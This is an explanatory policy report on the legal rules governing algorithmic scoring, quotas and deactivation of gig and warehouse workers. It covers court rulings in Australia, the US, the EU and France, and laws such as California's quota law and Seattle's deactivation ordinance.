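A worker can't answer an allegation without knowing what it is. Uber Eats warned a courier named Khan after a complaint of sexual misconduct in 2024 and again after a complaint of inappropriate behaviour in 2025. It didn't clearly tell him what he was accused of doing either time, even when he asked. The Fair Work Commission held that neither warning met the code's requirements (*FWC Bulletin*, 2026).

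Because Uber had not followed the code, the Commission decided for itself what had happened. It found that the 2024 incident had probably taken place, because trip data partly supported the complaint and the customer had answered Uber's follow-up questions and had no history of unfounded complaints. But Uber had not deactivated Khan for that incident, and it could not establish the "multiple instances" it gave as its reason in 2025.

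Uber has lost other cases for similar reasons. In November 2025 the Fair Work Commission found in *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025) that Uber had breached the code when it removed a driver in Perth, and ordered it to take him back. In May 2026 the Commission made the same order for a driver accused of dangerous driving and inappropriate behaviour. Sadler (2026) reports in *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* that Uber had told the driver too little about the allegations and had not properly investigated them.

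Uber argues that the new laws put passengers at risk. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that the company raised its concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator after one of the Commission's decisions. Khan's case gives this worry some basis, because it shows that a company can lose on procedure even when the tribunal believes part of a serious complaint. However, the code lets a platform suspend a worker immediately, without a warning, when the worker's conduct justifies it, so the platform can keep them off the road while it investigates. The safety argument is also much weaker for low ratings, which may be about cold food or a slow lift.

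A platform can't avoid a ruling by letting the worker back in. After a driver named Hotak applied to the Fair Work Commission (2025), Uber restored his account and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In September 2025 the Commission still ordered Uber to reactivate him and compensate him for lost pay. Without the order for lost pay, a company could remove people on weak evidence, reinstate those who complained and leave them unpaid for the weeks in between.

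### Scores that teachers could not check

The best-known American case about a productivity score involved schoolteachers. From 2011, Houston's school district used a "value-added" model to help decide which teachers' contracts to renew. This kind of model predicts each pupil's test result, mainly from earlier results, and credits the teacher with the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a class was expected to average 70 and averaged 73, the teacher's value added would be about 3 points before statistical adjustments. The software company SAS ran the model and kept its source code and some of its methods secret.

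Seven teachers and their union sued. Their expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available, and the district admitted that it did not check them itself. In May 2017 federal judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could take their claim to trial. The US Constitution forbids public bodies to take away someone's property without due process, and property can include the right to a job under contract. The judge held that this protection could require the district to give teachers enough information to verify their scores.

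Correcting a mistake was difficult because the scores depended on each other. If the district changed one teacher's result, it might have to recalculate everybody else's, and it told teachers that this would be too costly. The judge compared the system to a house of cards. Rankings have the same weakness. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest ten of 200 workers, and one of the ten shows that a broken conveyor held her up. Correcting her rate moves the eleventh-slowest worker into the bottom ten. The employer then has to warn that worker or issue only nine warnings. For time off task, Amazon's guidance for its JFK8 warehouse let managers warn the next worker.

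The teachers lost their other main arguments. They said the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, but the judge replied that the Constitution allows a government to use a blunt instrument. A score could therefore be badly flawed and still lawful, as long as teachers could check it. This rule makes some sense, because people who can check a score can also expose its flaws and campaign against it.

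The district settled in October 2017, before any trial. It agreed not to use value-added scores to end a teacher's contract while the scores remained unverifiable, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The ruling is therefore one judge's view of what the teachers could argue, and no higher court reviewed it. It has little direct use for warehouse workers or drivers, because the constitutional right applies only against public bodies.

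### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar question in a dispute about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check using a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the company had reached that result.

On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

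The judgment was about credit, but workers have the same right when an employer in the EU uses their personal data to make an automated decision about them. A company could easily explain a score like the one at Uber Eats. In the invented example above, it could say, "We count every rating since your first notification. You had 44 positive ratings out of 54 and needed 46." A courier could understand this, see that ratings from before the final warning had decided the outcome, and challenge the decision to count them. A machine-learning model that combines hundreds of measurements is harder to explain, because the effect of changing one measurement may depend on all the others.

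Companies often respond that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that they can't simply refuse on those grounds. They have to show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. In Houston, the judge suggested overturning the policy of basing decisions on trade secrets, while letting the company keep them secret.

The Amsterdam appeal court applied the right to an explanation to work. It ordered Uber to explain automated systems that set fares and matched drivers with passengers, and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain how it produced a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver. Such scores can affect who gets work or comes under investigation, even though drivers may never see them.

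The EU court had already limited employers' ability to avoid these duties by buying a score from another firm and making the final decision themselves. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A manager who dismisses nearly everyone the software recommends for dismissal may therefore not count as the real decision-maker.

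### What an employer may record and keep

In December 2023, France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its collection of data rather than the decisions based on it. The regulator objected in particular to three indicators: one for very fast scans, set at 1.25 seconds, one for scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and one for interruptions of one to ten minutes. It thought such detailed measurement could put workers under constant pressure to justify even brief pauses.

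In December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that all three indicators were lawful and cut Amazon's fine to €15 million. But it agreed with the regulator that Amazon should not have kept every indicator on every worker for 31 days. An employer in France may therefore compute detailed measures of speed and idle time if it has a good enough reason, but it can't store them all for a month just because they might be useful.

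Averaging a score over several weeks makes it more reliable, but an employer can do this without keeping a record of every gap. It could store each worker's weekly average and delete the scans used to calculate it.

Deleting the details makes it harder for workers to appeal. Someone accused of an 11-minute gap may need the log to show that several colleagues stopped scanning at the same moment, which would point to a fault in the conveyor. An employer could keep the records that led to a warning until the time for appeals has passed, and let only the people involved in the appeal see them. The objection to storing everything about everyone would be weaker for a small file about one dispute.

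The decision also does not settle whether Amazon could fairly dismiss someone because of the three indicators. Even if an employer is allowed to record that a scanner was inactive for 12 minutes, it may still treat the worker unfairly by refusing to ask why.

### Where the rulings agree and conflict

The four cases that dealt with explanations or reviews set different requirements:

| Case | Notice of the rule | Reasons and data | Human judgement |
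|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyub | The standard and method, before the company applies them | Prompt notice of the decision | Someone free to weigh the worker's explanation |
| Houston | Not decided | Enough information to verify the score | Not decided |
| Amsterdam | Not decided | An explanation of automated decisions | More than a symbolic check |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Not decided | A clear account of how the data led to the result | Not decided |

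The most important conflict is over what information a worker needs. The Houston judge focused on whether teachers could check a calculation, which requires the data and the formula. The EU court focused on whether a person could understand it, and thought a formula might make that harder. A worker may need both, because a plain summary can hide an arithmetical error and a spreadsheet of 10,000 scans won't help someone who doesn't know which scans mattered. A union or an independent expert could check the calculation for workers who receive only the summary, as the driver centre's lawyers in Washington did with back pay.

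The rulings also differ on what a company gains from human review. In the EU, a company can avoid the restrictions on fully automated decisions by having a person conduct a real review, and may then owe the worker a less detailed explanation under that part of the law. In Australia, having a reviewer did not excuse Uber from disclosing its method. The Australian approach seems better suited to ratings, because a reviewer who relies on a misleading score will often repeat the error.

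The remedies differ as well. Ayyub and Bandameeda got their work back and were entitled to lost pay. The Houston settlement protected teachers from future decisions based on unverifiable scores. In Amsterdam, drivers mainly won information, which they could use in a further claim. The French fine went to the state, so it may deter Amazon but does not help a worker who received a warning because of the data.

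None of these courts set a minimum for how reliable a score must be. A platform could meet most of the requirements above by announcing the ten-rating test in advance, explaining it clearly and letting a reviewer consider any excuse. A courier with 90% positive ratings overall would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. Keeping the account would then depend on the reviewer understanding that two thumbs down in ten can easily be bad luck.

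## Laws and proposals: disclosure, human review and limits on scoring

Ayyub got his account back partly because Uber Eats had judged him by a method it never disclosed. A ruling like that comes after the harm and helps only workers who bring a case. Legislators have tried to set rules in advance. Most of these rules require employers to disclose their targets or put a person in charge of the decision, and a few forbid certain uses of scores.

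| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California quota law | Warehouse employers with 100 workers at one site or 1,000 in the state | In force since January 2022 |
| Minnesota quota law | Warehouse employers with 250 workers at one site or 1,000 in the state | In force since August 2023 |
| Washington State quota law | Warehouse employers with more than 100 workers at one site or 1,000 in the state | In force since July 2024 |
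| GDPR, Article 22 | People in the EU affected by fully automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, employment duties | Workers assessed by high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Australian deactivation code | Platform workers with at least six months' regular work | In force since February 2025 |
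| Seattle deactivation ordinance | App workers, except ride-hailing drivers, at companies with 250 or more workers | In force since January 2025, with full city enforcement from June 2027 |

### Written quotas

California's law requires warehouse employers to give new workers a written description of each quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for missing it. Employers can't discipline anyone for missing a quota they haven't disclosed. A quota is also unlawful if a worker who takes breaks, walks to the toilet and follows safety rules would miss it, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*.

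This last rule is hard to apply because the law doesn't set a maximum working speed. A quota of 1,700 items in a ten-hour shift is 170 an hour. If breaks and trips to the toilet take up an hour, the worker has to average about 189 an hour in the other nine. Whether the quota prevents breaks depends on whether people can safely work at that speed.

Workers who think a quota cost them their breaks can ask for their own speed data from the past 90 days, which the employer must provide within 21 days. If the employer punishes them within 90 days of their first request of the year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

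In 2024 California's labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, cited Amazon for failing to provide written quotas at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. She fined the company $5,901,700, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations between 20 October 2023 and 9 March 2024, Insurance Journal reported. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. For each worker, that is about 20 violations, or one a week, and just under $2,000 in penalties.

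Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas, because it judged each worker over a long period against the whole site's performance. García-Brower said the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of comparison between colleagues.

Amazon's argument has some force. The law defines a quota as a requirement to work at a specified speed, or to complete a set amount of work in a set time, where a worker who falls short may be penalized. If an employer only warns the slowest 5% each week, nobody can know on Monday how many items will be enough by Friday. But by its own account, Amazon also set a target based on recent rates, and disciplined workers for their rate only if they missed it. That target was a number, and Amazon could have written it down. The definition covers standards under which a worker "may" be penalized, so it shouldn't matter that most people who missed the target received no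 warning.

Carrie Stone, who worked at Moreno Valley, said she got a write-up for missing her rate by 1% on a day when she didn't know the target, CalMatters reported. Her account is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of its rules. If rates average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the target at the 25th percentile is 93.3, and someone 1% below it is faster than about 22% of colleagues. Her manager may have applied a stricter standard, or the 1% may have referred to something else, but she would have needed the written target to find out.

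Amazon appealed the citation. CalMatters expected the appeals to take years, and neither side appears to have announced a result by early December 2026. The outcome matters beyond the fine because, if peer comparison doesn't count as a quota, an employer could avoid much of the law by ranking its workers.

Other states have broader definitions. New York's law covers any "similar type of performance standard" that can lead to discipline, according to the text quoted in the Teamsters' *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act*. It also covers systems that divide a worker's time into time on and off task. Employers there must state the quota that applies each time they penalise a worker, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 781* shows. In Washington State, a "rate" or "production expectation" can be a quota whatever the employer calls it, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries'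 *Warehouse Quota Standards Q&A*.

Minnesota gives workers the most data. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Warehouse Distribution Worker Safety*, they can ask up to four times a year for their own speed data and for combined figures on similar workers at the same site. They don't need to suspect a violation first, and the employer must respond within four business days. When an employer disciplines a worker over a quota or dismisses one for any reason, it must give the worker their last 90 days of data at the same time. It must also announce a quota increase at least one working day before the increase applies.

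A ranked worker needs those combined figures. If she learns only that she packed 92 boxes an hour, she can't tell whether she was really among the slowest. If the figures showed that a quarter of her colleagues packed fewer than 90, she could challenge the warning. But the law requires only a summary, so an employer could report just the average, and she still wouldn't know how many colleagues were slower.

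Minnesota cited Amazon in April 2024 for not giving workers written quotas and for a violation related to ergonomic hazards. Amazon contested both, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, and again denied using fixed quotas. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Amazon’s Shakopee warehouse, new state law puts spotlight on worker safety* reports that Amazon's fine was $10,500. That is less than California's penalty for six workers, so a broad definition may have little effect on a large company unless penalties grow with the number of workers.

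### Requiring a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

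The word "solely" leaves a large gap. If a manager reads every warning the software drafts but cancels hardly any, the employer can still say a person made each decision. The worker then has to argue that the manager's part was only symbolic, as the Uber drivers did in Amsterdam, or that the manager relied so heavily on the score that the software effectively decided. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its version, which now allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond and get human review.

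The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for deactivations. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if software only supported the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which would help a courier with thousands of good ratings who would otherwise start from zero.

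EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline still has to rely on the GDPR and existing national rules.

The directive doesn't cover warehouses, shops or call centres unless the work comes through a platform. The AI Act applies in those workplaces too, and classes AI systems that evaluate workers, or help decide promotions and dismissals, as high-risk. Employers will have to inform workers before using such a system and assign its oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule it. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

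Adams-Prassl points out in *Regulating AI at Work* that some management software may not meet the act's definition of AI. The act may not cover a program that divides items by hours, sorts the results and flags the lowest 5%, because the program only follows steps that people wrote. It should cover a language model that marks phone calls. A warehouse worker could then have fewer rights than a call-centre agent even if both lost their jobs over a score.

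Australia's deactivation code requires platforms to warn workers, tell them the reason for a proposed deactivation and have a person consider their reply. A deactivation is unlawful only if it is both unfair and inconsistent with the code, so a platform that follows every step has a complete defence. This is why procedure decided so many of the Australian cases, and why workers depend heavily on how strictly the Fair Work Commission interprets those steps.

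The United States has no general equivalent. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about discipline or discharge, but it doesn't require human review. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces or largely replaces human decisions about matters like pay and dismissal, and companies must comply by January 2027. These rules have the same weakness as Article 22, because a company can avoid them by keeping a person genuinely involved and may falsely claim to have done so.

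### Limits on how employers use scores

Seattle's ordinance limits why companies can deactivate workers, as well as how. Companies can't deactivate workers for turning down offers or working too few hours, or "based solely on a quantitative metric derived from aggregate customer ratings", as Courthouse News quotes the text. Falling below DoorDash's minimum of 4.2 stars would therefore not be enough on its own for the company to remove a courier there.

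The word "solely" may create a loophole here too. A company could deactivate couriers who have both a low average rating and two late deliveries in a month. If nearly every courier is late twice a month, the rating still determines who stays. From June 2027, the city could check whether such a policy meets the ordinance's requirements that companies apply their rules consistently and keep penalties proportionate.

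Until 1 June 2027, Seattle can check only whether a company followed the deactivation procedure, which includes giving 14 days' notice, handing over the records behind the decision and answering a challenge within 14 days. After that, it will also be able to check whether the deactivation was justified. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, the company will then have to show that a violation of its policy more likely than not occurred, and that it investigated fairly. Workers can already challenge the reason themselves, including in a civil case, but a lawsuit may cost more than a courier could recover.

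According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 249 workers had asked the city about the ordinance by March 2026. The city helped more than 30 of them get their accounts back and made companies redo the deactivation process correctly in over 20 cases. About one inquiry in eight led to a reactivation, but some of the workers may only have wanted information, so this isn't a success rate for complaints.

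Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, tried to block the ordinance before it took effect. Kroman reports in *Judge allows Seattle driver deactivation law to go into effect* that Uber argued the city was forcing it to publish policies it disagreed with and to work with couriers it considered unsafe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the companies with a brief on compelled speech. District judge Marsha Pechman refused to block the law, finding that it regulated conduct and left the companies free to criticise it.

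On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal to block Seattle's ordinance in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The majority held that deactivating an account isn't expression. Even if the ordinance did regulate speech, that speech would be commercial and have weaker constitutional protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026). The judges also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, because they thought an ordinary person could understand its requirement that deactivation policies be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations.

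The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the ordinance while the case continued. It strongly suggests that the ordinance is valid but doesn't settle the question. In June the city was opposing the companies' request for the court to reconsider (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*).

EU law also limits what employers may measure. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in the EU therefore can't score how angry an agent sounds. The ban doesn't cover software that infers anger from the words of a transcript, so some sentiment scores remain legal. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional states or using data to predict whether workers will join a union.

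Under Minnesota's quota law, the state must investigate a warehouse for violations if its injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. With an average of 4.8 cases per 100 workers, as in US warehouses in 2023, the threshold would be 6.24. Amazon's US average that year was 6.54. The state doesn't have to prove that quotas caused the injuries before it investigates, which avoids the problem that defeated Washington's case over the pace of work. It would still have to find a violation before it could penalise the employer.

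### Whether disclosure is enough

The argument for disclosure is that workers need to know their scores and how they are calculated in order to contest them. The Houston teachers couldn't check their scores without the data, and Ayyub couldn't object to a running total he didn't know about. If workers knew the scoring rules, they could also challenge them under older laws on discrimination, safety and pay.

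One objection to disclosing how a score works is that workers will use the knowledge to raise their scores without doing more work. If a warehouse counts a kettle and a pair of socks as one item each, a worker who knows this can leave the kettles for colleagues. But secrecy does little to prevent this, because experienced workers learn the rule anyway and newcomers end up with the kettles. Weighting items by size would remove the reason to avoid kettles.

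The objection is stronger for fraud detection. If Uber announced that its software flags couriers after six deliveries to the same address in a day, someone running a scheme would stop at five. Uber could keep the number secret and still tell an accused courier which deliveries looked suspicious. McDougall could then have explained straight away that one customer ordered coffee several times a day. Telling only the accused courier, after the event, helps cheats much less than publishing the rule, though people running an organised scheme could compare notices and work out part of it.

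In *Data Laws at Work*, law professor Dubal (2025) makes the more basic objection that EU data law treats workers like consumers, who can refuse a service if they dislike its terms. But workers are legally subordinate to their employer, and many lack the time, money or technical knowledge to use their data rights. Disclosure also helps mainly when it exposes a breach of another law, and Dubal argues that many scoring systems do harm that no law forbids. These systems constantly compare workers with each other, so a worker can do everything the job requires and still fail.

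If an employer warns the slowest 5% of its workers each week, publishing the formula, the data and everyone's rank wouldn't reduce the number of warnings. Disclosure might even make people work faster, since each worker could see how far they are from the bottom.

Dubal's main evidence is the Amsterdam litigation. Drivers won important rulings against Uber and Ola but have not been able to use the information to reduce the harm systematically. This may be partly because Uber didn't provide the required explanation until a court imposed penalties, and perhaps not fully even then. The case is therefore evidence of weak enforcement as well as of the limits of disclosure. Dubal also notes that the data could still help drivers prove that the platforms are their employers, which would give them other rights.

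The objection applies less to fixed thresholds. Ayyub could have worked towards the 85% standard if Uber had told him about it from the start, and Stone could have aimed for her target if she had known it. A worker who knows that 93 items an hour is enough can stop worrying after reaching that rate. Ranking doesn't allow this because workers never know how much is enough.

A strict disclosure law could also lead employers to replace a ranking with a fixed target. California bars employers from disciplining workers for missing undisclosed quotas. If a ranking counts as a quota, an employer would have to announce the cut-off before the work began, but the cut-off for the slowest 5% can't be known until afterwards. The employer could instead use last month's cut-off as this month's minimum. With rates averaging 100 items an hour and a standard deviation of 10, that would be 83.6. If 1,000 workers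 all sped up by five items an hour, about 16 would fall below the minimum, compared with 50 under a ranking. The employer could raise the minimum again next month, so the required pace could still rise, but more slowly. This effect also depends on California winning its dispute with Amazon over what counts as a quota.

Dubal proposes that lawmakers forbid harmful practices directly, as older workplace laws do. A ban on dismissing people for their rank would be simple to state, but ranks have the advantage that problems that slow everyone equally don't affect them. An employer that used a fixed target instead would need to lower it on days when a fault slowed the whole building, and the law might have to require this. A ban on all ranking would go further than the evidence supports, since the German warehouse told workers their ranks with no apparent harm when hardly anyone risked dismissal.

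Eight proposals by Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, combine restrictions with disclosure and review. They would prohibit automated dismissal in all circumstances and ban monitoring of workers in private spaces, outside work and during conversations with their representatives. Employers would have to assess the effects of their systems every year. They would also have to tell workers what data a system uses, how it weights the data and what can follow from a score. Workers would get this information when they apply, when they receive a job offer and at least once a year after that.

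Individual workers can easily get too much information, so the proposals also give the details to their representatives, along with access to individual data if the workers consent. This partly answers Dubal's point about resources. A courier with one low score can't tell whether an exclusion is unusual, but a union with data on 500 couriers could find that those who deliver to apartment blocks get twice as many thumbs down. Access to this data would help least where workers have no representatives, as in much of the platform economy.

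Another proposal would allow algorithmic management only if it is strictly necessary to carry out the employment contract, meet a legal duty or protect someone's vital interests. Employers could no longer rely on their "legitimate interests", a flexible ground in the GDPR that Amazon used to defend its scanner indicators in France. A warehouse may well need to record who scanned a parcel, but it would have trouble showing that it strictly needs to record every one-minute pause.

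The ban on automated dismissal would change less than it seems to, because a manager could still read the same list and dismiss the lowest-ranked 5% by hand. None of the main court rulings so far has set a minimum standard for the score itself, so Adams-Prassl's proposed right to accurate decisions based on valid systems could do more. Under such a right, a courier could argue that ten ratings are too few to justify a dismissal, even if the platform had disclosed the rule and a person had reviewed the case. Lawmakers would still have to decide how accurate a score must be. They could reasonably start from the fact that, at a reliability of 0.5, most workers flagged as the slowest 5% are not actually in that group.

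Adams-Prassl doesn't regard the technology as harmful in itself. The proposals cite software that BT, the telecoms company, used to assign repair jobs to its field engineers. Engineers helped design the software, which cut costs while letting them keep some say over their schedules. But people tend to accept software that assigns work more readily than software that evaluates them, so the example may not show that workers would welcome a score they had helped design.

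### Employers' objections

Notices and reviews cost money, and how much depends on what triggers them. A law that requires a notice for every spreadsheet could create a lot of paperwork without protecting workers much, which was Newsom's concern. The quota laws are narrower, since they apply to large warehouses where missing a quota can lead to discipline. García-Brower said that many of the employers her office had contacted complied, and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices as a result. Her office had an interest in presenting the law as workable, but writing down a target that managers already use can't be very expensive.

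Human review costs more. If a platform spends an hour reviewing each of 1,000 deactivations, and a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, the total is $50,000. If the reviews find 100 mistakes, each correction costs $500, a little more than the $400 a week that McDougall lost when he had to rely on a second app. If they find only ten, each costs $5,000, and the platform might do more good by spending the money on better software. The case for reviewing every deactivation therefore depends on the error rate, which platforms know much better than anyone else. Seattle's ordinance requires companies to give the city data on how often and why they deactivate workers, which could eventually help to settle whether full review is worth the money.

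Safety is the most serious objection. Seattle lets companies deactivate a worker immediately for "egregious misconduct" and investigate afterwards, so the notice period doesn't keep a dangerous courier at work. The standard of proof makes it harder to be cautious. Suppose 100 couriers each face a complaint that has a 40% chance of being true, and no further evidence turns up. From June 2027 the law would require a company to let all 100 work, including about 40 who did what the customer said. If the company could remove them all, about 60 innocent people would lose their income. Many people would accept that for complaints of assault, but hardly anyone would for rudeness. A lower standard of proof for violence, with back pay for workers later cleared, would address the objection without weakening protection against low ratings.

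Companies also say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a poor argument against the quota laws, which require companies to disclose the quota and the penalty for missing it, but not source code. It is stronger when a model combines hundreds of signals that took years to develop. Under the EU court's approach, a regulator or judge sees the disputed details and decides how much the worker may know. This protects real secrets, but it is slow, and a courier who has lost an account may need an answer within days. A platform could give the courier the reason and the evidence immediately and leave only the dispute about the formula for later.
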